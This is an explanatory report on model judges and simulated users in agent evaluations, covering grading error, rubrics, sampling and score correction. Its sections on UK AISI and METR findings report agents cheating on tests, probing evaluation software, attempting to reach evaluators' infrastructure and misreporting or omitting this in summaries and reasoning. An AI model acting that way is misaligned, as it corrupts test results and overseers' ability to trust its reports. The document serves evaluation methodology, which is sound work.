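# Language models as judges and simulated defenders in agent evaluations: bias, capability limits and grading error

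## What model judges and simulated counterparts do in an agent evaluation

An agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. To test what an agent can do or whether it behaves safely, evaluators give it a task in a controlled environment, record the run and score the record. They often use other language models in the test. One may grade the run, and another may play the person or system the agent interacts with. Developers of customer-service software test this way, and so do government institutes that look for fraud, data leaks and sabotage. The score depends on these other models as well as on the agent, so anyone who builds such a test or decides whether to trust its results needs some idea of how much they affect it.

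### One test from start to score

In an invented example, a broadband company plans to let an agent handle its customers' accounts. The agent can look up an account, change an address, issue a credit and write to the customer. The company's written policy allows the agent to discuss an account only with the account holder, after an identity check. The company wants to know how often the agent gives a customer's private data to somebody else.

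A language model plays the caller in place of a real customer. Its instructions, which the agent never sees, are to pose as Dana Reed and ask for a copy of her last bill. It must then say that her former husband has an account at his new address and that she needs his phone number for the removal firm. If the agent refuses, the model must press it twice more. This model is a simulated counterpart, meaning a language model that plays someone or something the agent deals with, such as a user, the target of a scam, a colleague, or a tool whose output the model makes up.

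In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of retail and airline customer service, a language model plays the customer. It receives a hidden instruction and the conversation so far, then writes the next message without seeing the agent's tool calls. When it produces a stop signal, the episode ends and scoring begins. Because the model samples its words afresh each time, two runs from the same instruction can produce different conversations.

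Each run produces a trajectory, which is the full record of messages, tool calls, tool results and the final answer. The final answer alone can be misleading. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. In the broadband test, the agent may instead tell Dana that it cannot help after copying the phone number into a service note that goes to her by e-mail.

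Another language model, the judge, now reads the trajectory and decides whether the agent disclosed private data about anyone other than the verified caller. To check the judge's accuracy, the company asks two privacy specialists to read a sample of the same trajectories and agree on a verdict for each, without seeing the judge's. Their verdict is the reference label, which evaluators treat as correct and compare with the judge's verdict. A trusted automatic check can sometimes supply the reference label instead.

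*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a real exercise close to this design, but with fixed task prompts and no simulated customer. AI safety institutes and government offices from nine jurisdictions tested two agents for fraud and for leaks of sensitive information. Two judge models graded every trajectory. Human annotators also labelled the trajectories, on sheets that left out the judges' assessments to avoid influencing their labels.

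In security tests, a language model can also act as a simulated defender. Suppose the company also asks whether criminals could use an agent to break into its account database. Evaluators would put the attacking agent on a cyber range, a network of machines built for testing attack and defence. They could have another language model defend the network by watching the logs, closing holes and repairing damage during the attack. If this defender is weak, almost any attacker gets through, and the score no longer separates a good attacker from a mediocre one. The test has then reached its capability ceiling, the point beyond which a score reflects the limits of the judge or counterpart rather than the ability of the tested agent.

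### Why evaluators use models in these roles

The cheapest way to grade an agent is with a program, and sometimes that is enough. Yao and colleagues wrote their tasks so that only one final state of the database could be right, then compared the agent's result with it. Preparing the tasks was slow, because they ran each retail task more than 40 times to find ambiguous instructions. They concede that a full score does not prove that the agent followed the policy, because it may reach the right state without asking for the required confirmation.

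A leak is harder to detect with code. The agent might read out the phone number, confirm a number that Dana guesses, or give all but the last two digits, and it can decline in many acceptable ways. A search for the exact number catches only the first kind of leak. Rigid programs also reject good work. Anthropic describes a grader on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for reproducing published research results, that marked 96.12 wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991… After staff fixed this and other faults and gave the agent a less restrictive software harness, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%.

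People can read for meaning, but they are slow and expensive. Seah and colleagues describe an exercise with two agents and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Even with one run per task, that makes about 2,800 trajectories for human annotators to label. Having people play the customer would cost even more, because they would have to repeat every conversation whenever the company changed its agent.

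The usual name for model grading, "LLM-as-a-judge", comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wanted a substitute for slow and costly human ratings of chatbot answers to open-ended questions. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They also recorded the first well-known faults of model judges, including biases towards whichever answer came first and towards long answers.

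That 80% concerns preferences between chatbot answers. It does not apply to agents, because the judge in the broadband test must establish what happened over a long series of actions. On agent trajectories, Seah and colleagues found that one judge disagreed with the human annotators in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. These figures come from small samples and two models, so they don't give a general error rate, but they are reason enough to check a judge before using it.

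### Misreading a run and changing a run

An evaluation score can be wrong because the model judge misread what happened or because the simulated counterpart changed what happened. The two faults may shift the score by the same amount, but they need different fixes.

Suppose the agent reads Dana her own phone number, and the judge misattributes the number and returns "leak". The verdict is wrong, but the saved trajectory still shows what the agent did. Now suppose the model playing Dana accepts the first refusal and says goodbye, despite instructions to press twice more. The agent never faces the pressure the company wanted to test, so even a correct verdict of no leak tells the company nothing about how the agent treats a persistent caller.

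Evaluators can correct a judge's error by regrading, without running the agent again, if they saved complete trajectories. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes a command for this in Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The command applies a different scorer to a saved log and by default keeps the old scores beside the new ones. A short script can do the same with several grader models in turn.

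When a simulated counterpart makes an error, the conversation has to be run again, because rereading the transcript cannot show what the agent would have done had Dana persisted. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents for customer and staff services. Before scoring, automatic checks examine each conversation for mistakes by the simulated user, and the software regenerates the conversations that fail. Across four systems, 12.0% of trials needed a new run. The checks are themselves model judges, so they may miss some spoiled conversations.

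Changing the simulated counterpart can change an agent's score even when nothing else varies. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested one agent with seven different simulated users on 375 customer-service tasks, and the agent's mean score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. With one run per task, chance explains some of that spread, but hardly all of it. A good score also doesn't show that the simulated user behaved as instructed. In 24.4% of the episodes that the agent completed successfully, the simulated user had broken its instructions, most often by volunteering information before the agent asked for it.

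Estimates of how often simulated users make mistakes vary widely. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), annotators found mistakes by the simulated user in 47% of airline conversations, and mistakes serious enough to make the task impossible in 13%. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), annotators found mistakes that serious in only 4 of 194 trajectories, about 2%. The tasks differ, so the lower rate does not show that simulated users have become reliable in general. These figures all come from customer service, where the user normally wants the agent to succeed.

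Evidence from safety tests is more limited, but one study found grading errors. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four models, acting as research assistants inside an AI company, would sabotage safety research. One language model played the human user and wrote the results of tool calls, and another model acted as a grader that looked for sabotage. The grader flagged a small share of runs. People reviewed a subset of the flagged runs and found that all of them were false alarms, mostly because the tested model had given a reasonable justification for a poor but innocent choice.

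The model playing the user caused a different problem. Its instructions were to look for misalignment, and it sometimes made a harmless task sound worrying. For instance, it turned a request to improve a model's mathematics into a request to teach models to solve homework problems instead of giving pedagogical advice, and the tested models sometimes refused. A better grader would still have counted these refusals, because they really occurred. Souly and colleagues removed the pressure to find misalignment from the instructions and ran the scenarios again. Refusals fell for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, so the same change in a counterpart's behaviour can affect two agents in opposite directions.

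### Counting a judge's errors

To measure a judge, evaluators first decide which event to count, then compare the judge's verdicts with the reference labels. A positive is a verdict that the event occurred. In the broadband test the event is a leak, so a positive is a bad result. Suppose the specialists label 200 trajectories and the comparison gives the following invented counts.

| | Judge: leak | Judge: no leak | Total |
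|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference label: leak** | 32 (true positives) | 8 (false negatives) | 40 |
| **Reference label: no leak** | 16 (false positives) | 144 (true negatives) | 160 |
| **Total** | 48 | 152 | 200 |

A false positive is a clean run that the judge marks as a leak, and a false negative is a leak that it misses. Three rates follow from the counts:

- Sensitivity (*s*) is the share of real leaks that the judge catches: 32 of 40, or 80%.
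- The false positive rate (*f*) is the share of clean runs that it marks as leaks: 16 of 160, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of its positives that are correct: 32 of 48, or about 67%.

The judge flags leaks in 24% of runs, while the specialists found them in 20%. Evaluators who know *s* and *f* can correct the judge's rate using formulas derived in a later section.

The rate of disagreement between judge and specialists doesn't show how far, or in which direction, the judge's errors shift the measured leak rate. Here they disagreed in 24 of 200 cases, or 12%, and the judge's errors made the agent look somewhat worse than it is. A judge that missed 24 of the 40 leaks and raised no false alarms would also disagree in 12% of cases, but it would put the leak rate at 8% instead of 20%, making the agent look much safer than it is.

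Precision depends on how common the event is. If a safer agent leaks in only 10 of 200 runs, and *s* and *f* stay the same, the judge catches 8 of the leaks and wrongly flags 19 of the 190 clean runs. Its precision drops to about 30%, even though it is no worse at judging individual runs. This matters most in safety tests, where the event is often rare. Reading only the flagged runs, as in the review of supposed sabotage, gives an estimate of precision but not of sensitivity, because any missed cases are among the runs nobody read.

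Whether an error is a false positive or a false negative also depends on which event is being counted. Seah and colleagues counted safe behaviour, a "pass", and found the judges mostly more lenient than people. Some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question; human annotators failed them for partial compliance, but some judges passed them. Those verdicts are false positives if the event is a pass, but false negatives if it is harmful behaviour. A judge's accuracy is also limited by the agreed definition of a leak, and the annotators in that exercise sometimes disagreed about what counted as harm. One borderline question was whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

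### When the agent gets several attempts

A fraudster who fails once can call again, so a single success rate may not give the company the information it needs. Two measures cover repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It comes from code generation, where one working program is enough. Pass^k is the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. Yao and colleagues proposed it for work such as customer service, where an agent has to get the same request right every time.

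If each attempt independently succeeds half the time, then over three attempts pass@k is 87.5% (one minus the 12.5% chance of three failures) and pass^k is 12.5%. Anthropic warns that attempts may not be independent, because leftover files or other shared state can make them fail or succeed together.

When the attempts are attacks, evaluators call pass@k the attack success rate at *k*. This measure suits the broadband company, for which even one leak to a persistent caller is unacceptable. But each additional call gives the judge another chance to report a leak that didn't happen.

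## Choosing the grader and what it is allowed to see

What a judge can read affects how often it reports leaks that did not happen or misses ones that did. Evaluators can grade a run with a program that checks the end state, a model that reads the final answer, a model that reads the whole trajectory, a model that can also inspect the environment, or a person. The cost per run rises roughly in that order. Anthropic recommends using programs where they work, models where a program is too rigid, and people sparingly, to check the other two.

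### Checking the end state with a program

A program can examine what the agent left behind, such as a database row, a file or a piece of software that now passes its tests. It costs almost nothing to run, gives the same answer every time and reads exact values. *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of desktop software tasks, compared the verdicts of a program and a model judge with human labels on 120 finished runs. The program agreed with the human labels on 113 runs, and the judge agreed on 95. The judge had to rely on what was visible on screen, where a nearly correct result can look correct and a terminal window shows only part of a long log.

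The gap was smaller on individual checklist items, with 97.3% agreement for the program and 92.2% for the judge. But a task can have several items, and one wrong item can change the verdict on the whole task, so the judge's error rate of about 8% per item became 21% per task.

Most of the work in using a program as the grader comes before the first run, because someone has to write a check for each task and make sure it matches the instructions. Anthropic describes benchmark tasks where the instructions were to reach a stated score but the grading code required agents to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions failed and did worse than models that ignored them. A program also misses anything that doesn't change the state it reads, such as the broadband agent reading a phone number aloud, which leaves the database the same.

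### Why an end-state check is not enough

Agents sometimes reach the right end state by breaking the rules. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) covers this in tests of hacking ability. The agent has to find a "flag", a sequence of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated system, and the rules limit what it may attack and how. A program can confirm that the flag is right, but the flag is the same whether the agent exploited the intended weakness or found the solution on the internet.

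AISI had a model read whole trajectories, including the agent's reasoning, and mark actions that fell outside the task's scope or broke its rules. All five tested models tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. Agents searched the web for solutions, attacked the machine they were running on and probed the evaluation software for the answer.

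These rates count attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. AISI staff also review transcripts by hand, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating has inflated their published capability results. They describe the rates as lower bounds because the monitoring model may have missed some cases. The rates are lower bounds only if false alarms are also rare. A monitor that wrongly flagged 3% of clean runs would add about a dozen flags in 475 runs. AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on known examples of cheating, but doesn't report how often it misses cheating or flags clean runs.

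An end-state check for the flag would have recorded one AISI run as an ordinary failure and missed its most serious event. AISI had accidentally set the agent a task that was impossible to solve. The agent wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and the attempt triggered a security alert.

Cheating can also make a headline result almost meaningless. In June 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In some runs the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and in another task it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored such runs.

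| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of its estimates robust, whether it counts cheating runs as failures, counts them as successes or discards them. Counting them as failures assumes that the model could not have solved the tasks honestly, which nobody observed. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a long time horizon, so the confidence interval became very wide. Even the standard figure depends on METR having detected the cheating, which an end-state check cannot do.

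Other evaluators now look for cheating too. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has built a tool that searches the transcripts of its past evaluations for it.

Anthropic warns against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid methods that the designers did not expect. In one airline task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better, but failed the test as written. A sensible compromise is to state the prohibited actions in the task, check the trajectory for them, and leave the rest of the method to the agent.

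### What a model judge can read

A judge that reads only the final answer is the cheapest model grader, and it is enough when the answer contains everything being graded. For example, the reply alone shows whether a chatbot wrote a phishing e-mail on request. Such a judge can also assess tone and completeness. But it cannot tell whether an agent did what it claims, and a confident closing message can mislead it.

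A judge that reads the whole trajectory can find a skipped identity check, a forbidden web search or a leak halfway through the conversation. But longer records cost more to grade, and some are too long for some judges. In a study by RAND, an American research institution, logs of agents ordering DNA ran to tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process), but one specialised grading model could accept only 4,096.

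A judge that sees only the record misses whatever the record leaves out. If a tool returns only "note saved", the judge cannot know that the note went to the caller by e-mail. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues more generally for giving judges tools, because a judge with a fixed text cannot obtain missing evidence before it decides.

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much tools help judges. They collected 516 labelled trajectories from web research, work with files and databases, and office software. For all but the web research, they replayed the agent's actions to restore the final state, then let the judge inspect it. They scored judges by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity and reaches 100 when both are perfect. With tools, F1 rose from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

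The gain from tools depended heavily on the task. For GPT-5 mini it was 31 points on PowerPoint tasks, where the text record shows little of what a slide looks like, and under 2 points on database tasks. Gemini 3 Pro without tools scored 75.1, higher than GPT-5 mini with them, so tools don't always make up for a weaker judge. More reasoning didn't reliably help GPT-5 mini, which did better at medium effort than at low, then slightly worse at high. These tests all measured whether an agent completed its task, so the size of the gain may differ in safety tests.

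Giving the judge tools makes grading slower and more expensive. Shi and colleagues needed a separate cloud machine for each office-software run, and their judges did better when they could take more turns. The environment must also stay as the agent left it, which is difficult on the open web. Evaluators should give the judge a read-only copy of the environment, because the judge may otherwise damage the evidence during its inspection.

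### When people should read the runs

Human graders can notice failures that nobody thought to put in the instructions, but their time is expensive. In a small pilot for the RAND study, non-experts took about five hours to grade 47 school essays at $60 an hour, or roughly $6 an essay. A trajectory can be many times longer than an essay, and privacy or security specialists usually charge more. Human graders also get tired and disagree with one another, so a single grader's verdict is a weak reference label.

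For most evaluations, the practical approach is for people to read a random sample of runs and any runs that the automatic graders could not settle. AISI's manual review for cheating takes more work, but a government institute has good reason to do it when deciding how dangerous a model is.

### Writing the rubric

A rubric is the set of questions and rules that a judge applies. Anthropic suggests that a task is clear enough when two experts working separately would reach the same verdict, and the same test works for a rubric. The question "Did the agent handle personal data properly?" fails this test because one reader might think of the identity check and another of how much data the agent looked up. A model judge may switch between these two readings from run to run.

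It is better to ask the judge about one thing at a time. One question might be whether the agent completed the identity check before discussing the account, and another whether anything the caller received revealed someone else's private data. Each question should specify where to look and what counts. For the second, the judge should examine the replies, e-mails and notes that the caller receives. Confirming a number that the caller guessed counts as a leak, but opening a record without passing anything on does not. It also helps to make the judge cite the step its verdict is based on, so that a person can check it in seconds.

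The judge needs an "Unknown" verdict, which Anthropic recommends because a judge that must choose may invent a reason for its choice. Evaluators then have to decide how to count these verdicts. Suppose a judge marks 40 of 200 runs as leaks, 146 as clean and 14 as "Unknown". The leak rate is 20% if all the unknown runs are clean and 27% if they are all leaks. Dropping them gives 21.5%, but that assumes leaks are as common among them as among the other runs. Leaks will be more common among them if the agent tends to leak in ways that are hard to follow. Evaluators should report the range or have people read the 14 runs.

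For most safety questions, a yes-or-no verdict is easier to test than a graded score. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested one model, Qwen 2.5-72B, as a grader of short-answer questions. Its grades agreed well with experts' when there were two possible verdicts and less well as the scale became finer. Excluding its least certain verdicts improved accuracy. A graded score also needs a threshold before anyone can calculate a false positive rate or sensitivity, and moving the threshold changes both.

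Graded scores are still useful for measuring partial progress. Anthropic gives the example of a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund, which is better than one that fails immediately. Graders can also assign categories. The chatbot dataset released with *Autorubric* (2026) mixes yes-or-no questions, ordered scales and categories. A leak test can combine a yes-or-no question, to measure how often leaks occur, with a category for the kind of data exposed, such as a phone number, an address or payment details.

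### RAND's comparison of five grading methods

More elaborate instructions do not necessarily make a judge more accurate. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND study by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), compared five ways of using a rubric. The simplest, the single-rubric method, gives the judge the whole rubric in one request. In metaprompting, a model first rewrites the rubric with more detailed rules and examples. The list-of-items method has the judge answer a separate yes-or-no question about each item, then adds up the answers. In criteria decomposition, a model splits the rubric into smaller criteria, and an algorithm sets their weights. The fifth method uses DSPy, a software tool that searches for the prompt wording with the smallest error on artificial examples.

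They tested these methods with five judge models on four datasets that experts had graded: school essays, biology answers, logs of agents ordering DNA, and 596 replies from HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests. They measured error as the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' score, as a share of the scale. On HarmBench, where they did not report results for the list-of-items method, the errors were as follows.

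| Judge model | Single rubric | Criteria decomposition | Metaprompting | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.8% | 23.5% | 43.6% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4o | 10.5% | 19.6% | 52.4% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.4% | 21.8% | 43.6% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.3% | 38.7% | 43.7% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.6% | 25.1% | 43.7% | 14.9% |

The single rubric had the lowest error for every model, although DSPy came close for three of them. Prometheus, an older model trained specifically for grading, had an error of 34.6% with the same rubric. Metaprompting had an error above 34.6% with all five judges, which is a good reason to test a rewritten rubric before using it. The paper suggests that the extra detail may have added noise, and that DSPy may have fitted its prompts too closely to the artificial examples.

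The best judge's 9.8% error on HarmBench means that it was off by about 0.3 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 3. Dev and colleagues made this scale by adding the grades of 0 or 1 that three people had given each reply, so the middle scores mean that the graders disagreed. The average error does not show whether the judge missed harmful replies or flagged harmless ones, so it cannot replace the false positive rate and sensitivity. HarmBench also consists of single replies. The study's only agent data were DNA-ordering logs, on which a single rubric with GPT-4.1 again did best, with an error of 3.8%, but there were only 70 logs and one expert graded each.

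Criteria decomposition tested something narrower than Anthropic's advice to grade each dimension with a separate judge, although these results seem to conflict with that advice. A model broke up the experts' rubric, an algorithm weighted the pieces using 85 artificial examples, and the total then had to reproduce an overall score. The list-of-items method is closer to what Anthropic recommends, because experts had written the items. On the biology answers, it reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5% but raised GPT-4.1's from 12.0% to 14.4%. With 48 answers, the increase for GPT-4.1 could easily be chance.

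Dividing a rubric into separate questions makes it clearer, whether the judge answers them in one request or several. RAND's results favour starting with one request and splitting the questions across several only if that reduces errors on labelled runs. The five judges RAND tested were older models without extended reasoning, so the ranking may differ for current ones.

### Hiding the agent's name and its own account

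Some judges favour certain models, so evaluators often hide which agent produced a run. They can remove model and company names and put every record in the same format. Shi and colleagues used a single format for their file and database trajectories to reduce bias from each model's style. An agent's phrasing and habits may still identify it. Grading a sample with and without the names will show whether the names affect the verdicts.

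Hiding the model's name can remove useful information. A search-and-replace for "Claude" will also rename a customer called Claude, and converting runs to a common format may drop error messages or timestamps that the judge needs. The judge also can't look for a particular model's usual tricks. The Decoder reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while Claude models got around the restrictions on their test environment. It is fairer to list all the known tricks in the rubric and check every agent's runs for each one.

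An agent's closing summary is less reliable than the record of its actions, so a judge should not treat a summary that reports no violations as evidence that there were none. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited, they did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable. Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases, according to The Decoder.

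But removing the agent's account altogether can cause false positives. In the sabotage tests described earlier, human reviewers cleared most of the flagged runs because of the model's justification. Without it, even a careful reader might have suspected sabotage. Evaluators who want to know whether an agent lies about its work also need its summary to compare with what it did.

To keep both kinds of evidence, an evaluator can ask the judge for a verdict on the actions and tool results first, then show it the summary and ask again. This doubles the number of requests. Runs in which the verdict changes are good ones for a person to read.

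### Choices for the customer-account test

The broadband company starts with a program that gives each invented customer a phone number and address found nowhere else, then searches everything the caller receives for exact copies of them. The program also records whether the agent ran the identity check and whether it opened the former husband's account.

Because this search misses partial and indirect leaks, a judge also reads the whole trajectory. Rather than give the judge tools, the company has the test software add a list of every message and e-mail that left the system to the end of each record, so the judge can read the service note that went to Dana. This takes far fewer resources than restoring the account system for every run. If the specialists find leaks by routes that the list doesn't cover, the company can add those routes or reconsider giving the judge tools.

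The judge answers the rubric's three questions in one request: whether the agent completed the identity check before discussing the account, whether anything that reached the caller revealed private data about another person, and, if so, what kind of data. The judge can answer the first two with "yes", "no" or "cannot tell", and must cite the step that supports its answer. Only the answer to the second question counts towards the leak rate.

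The software replaces the model's name with "agent" in the headings of the record but does not edit the conversation. The judge always sees the agent's last message to Dana, since that message may contain the leak. The judge gives its first verdict before it sees the case summary that the agent writes for the company's files.

The two privacy specialists draw their 200 trajectories at random. They also read every run that the judge could not decide, every run in which the summary changed the judge's verdict, and every run in which the program found a copied number but the judge found no leak. The company keeps these extra runs separate when it measures the judge's accuracy, because including so many difficult cases would make the judge look less accurate than it is.

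## Measuring a judge's error and correcting the score

The broadband company's two privacy specialists now have 200 trajectories to read. The company can use their labels to measure how often the judge is wrong and then correct the leak rate it reports. Both the measured error and the corrected rate depend on how the company chose the trajectories and what the specialists know when they read them.

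### Labelling a sample of runs

The trajectories should be a random sample of the runs that the reported leak rate will cover. If the specialists read only short runs, or only runs with a suspicious tool call, they learn how accurate the judge is on those runs only. The company should also finalize the judge's model and rubric before it draws the sample. It should exclude any trajectories it used to improve the rubric, because the judge will do unusually well on them.

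Two people should label each run separately, without seeing the judge's verdict. An annotator who knows the verdict tends to accept it in doubtful cases, which makes the judge look more accurate than it is. The annotation sheets in the international joint testing exercise left out the judges' assessments, but Seah and colleagues also write that the assessments were "available as a reference", so some annotators may have seen them.

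When the two readers disagree about a run, the company shouldn't simply drop it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, had two annotators look for defects in 80 conversations with an ordering agent. They agreed on 72, but one reported 15 defective conversations and the other 9. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a real defect. Dropping the disputed conversations would have removed nearly half of the known defects, probably including the hardest to spot. It is better for the two readers to review each disputed run together against the rubric, and for a third person to decide if they still disagree. The company should also keep the original labels, because frequent disagreement suggests that the rubric is unclear.

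The final labels go into the table of counts from the first section, where *s* was 80% (32 of 40 leaks) and *f* was 10% (16 of 160 clean runs). Each rate needs an interval. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for small counts, gives about 65% to 90% for *s* and 6% to 16% for *f*. The interval for *s* is much wider because the sample contained only 40 leaks.

The shortage is worse when the event is rare. If the agent leaks in 2% of runs, 200 random trajectories will contain about four leaks, too few to estimate *s* well. The company can find more leaks by reading every run that the judge flagged, as long as it also reads a random sample of the unflagged runs and scales up the number of leaks it finds in that sample.

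Suppose the judge flags 60 of 1,000 runs. The specialists read all 60 and confirm 40 leaks, then read 150 of the 940 unflagged runs and find 3 more. At that rate, the judge missed about 19 leaks in the 940 runs, and *s* is 40 out of 59, or 68%. Because this estimate rests on only 3 leaks in 150 runs, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 54, which puts *s* between 43% and 86%.

If the specialists had read only the 60 flagged runs, they would have found the same 40 leaks and 67% precision whether the judge had missed 54 leaks or none.

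### Why high agreement can hide missed harm

Evaluators often report the percentage of runs on which the judge agrees with people. When harm is rare, even a poor judge can have a high rate of agreement. If 20 of 1,000 runs are harmful, a judge that calls every run harmless agrees 98% of the time with a person who labels every run correctly.

Cohen's kappa is meant to correct for chance agreement. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reader labels a run harmful, from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest value that difference could have. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that labels every run harmless gets 0. But kappa doesn't distinguish missed harm from false alarms, as two invented judges of the same 1,000 runs show.

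| | Harmful runs caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) | Agreement | Kappa | Harm rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A** | 10 | 0 | 99% | 0.66 | 1% |
| **Judge B** | 20 | 20 | 98% | 0.66 | 4% |

Judge A misses half of the harmful runs. Judge B finds them all but reports a rate of 4%, twice the true rate. Both have a kappa of 0.66, which researchers commonly describe as "substantial" agreement.

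In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue that accuracy, precision and F1 share a weakness because all three depend on how common the event is. They recommend choosing judges by Youden's *J*, which is *s* − *f*, or by balanced accuracy, the average of *s* and 1 − *f*, which ranks judges in the same order. Judge B ranks higher, with a *J* of 0.98 to Judge A's 0.50. That ranking is right if someone will correct the rates or check the flagged runs. Without either step, Judge B's raw rate of 4% is further from the truth than Judge A's 1%, so a high *J* does not justify publishing a raw rate.

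### Two measurements on agents

The joint testing exercise is the broadest comparison of model judges with people on agent safety so far. Most of its tasks came from public benchmarks, with simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as retrieving someone else's chat history. Others were harmless requests. In some of these, a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send out private data. In others, the request left out a detail the agent needed to ask about. Native speakers checked the translations from English into eight languages. Each agent attempted each task once per language.

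One judge was a large closed model and the other a smaller open one whose developer claims support only for English. They disagreed with the annotators 15% to 41% of the time, depending on the judge and the language, and most often on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Both judges were usually too lenient, though on Mandarin Chinese they were stricter than the annotators. In one case, a judge treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In another, it recognised that the agent had started a harmful task but still recorded an "outright refusal".

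People passed roughly 35% of the runs. A judge that answered "fail" every time would have been useless, yet it would have disagreed with them in roughly 35% of cases, which is within the range of both real judges. The disagreement rates alone can't show how much better the real judges were, and Seah and colleagues do not report *s* and *f* in their overall results.

An agent could "fail" by doing harm, by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to use the tools, so some of the disagreements may have been about competence. The organisers also left out runs that annotators marked as impossible to assess. The judges had to pass or fail those runs, and in ordinary use their verdicts would count.

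These errors don't affect the main safety results, because the organisers calculated the agents' pass rates from the human labels. An additional test by South Korea's institute relied on the judges, and there a larger model did worse on the fraud tasks than its smaller version. Seah and colleagues consider mislabelling by the judge as one possible explanation, which nobody can rule out without human labels.

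*Catching One in Five* studies a customer service agent that takes food and drink orders in English and Mandarin for a coffee brand in Singapore. Employees of the company that built the agent wrote the paper. A program generated conversations of five to nine customer turns, and a model judge scored each one on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its replies. The judge could also write a note about a suspected bug. A separate automatic gate decided whether the conversation passed.

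In one batch, people reading the full transcripts found nine recurring problems. The gate had caught two of them (22%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects and the gate flagged nothing, so a company that reviewed only flagged conversations would have missed them all. The "one in five" in the title is a rough average over several batches, which Zhang and colleagues describe as an order-of-magnitude figure.

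The gate failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule. It never used the judge's scores, although the title suggests that the judge missed four defects in five. The judge wrote a suspected-bug note on 125 of 220 conversations. Of these, 114 concerned the contents of the cart or the confirmation of the order, and the judge marked 113 of them down under brand tone because the rubric had no better category. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detected the problem but the system discarded its findings.

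The study may overrate the judge, because it did not measure how often the judge's notes were wrong. Two annotators labelled 80 conversations and found defects in 19% and 11% of them, while the judge wrote notes on 57% of the larger set. If the 80 were typical, most of the notes were false alarms, even allowing for some defects that both annotators missed. In that case, connecting the notes to the gate would have caught more defects but also blocked many good conversations. The study is strong evidence that a gate can report zero defects when there are many, but it can't provide an error rate for the judge. The human findings also needed checking. In another batch, reviewers reported 147 suspected problems. A second review tried to refute each one and confirmed 85.

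### Correcting the measured rate

Evaluators who know *s* and *f* can work back from the judge's rate to the true one. Let *p* be the true share of runs with a leak and *q* the share that the judge flags. The judge flags a share *s* of the leaks and a share *f* of the clean runs, so

*q* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *q* = *f* + (*s* − *f*) × *p*, and therefore

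*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

Suppose a judge flags 30% of all runs, and is known to flag 90% of runs with leaks (*s*) and 10% of clean runs (*f*). The corrected leak rate is (30 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 25%. To check this, imagine 1,000 runs, 250 of them with leaks. The judge flags 225 of the leaks and 75 of the 750 clean runs, for a total of 300, or 30% of all runs.

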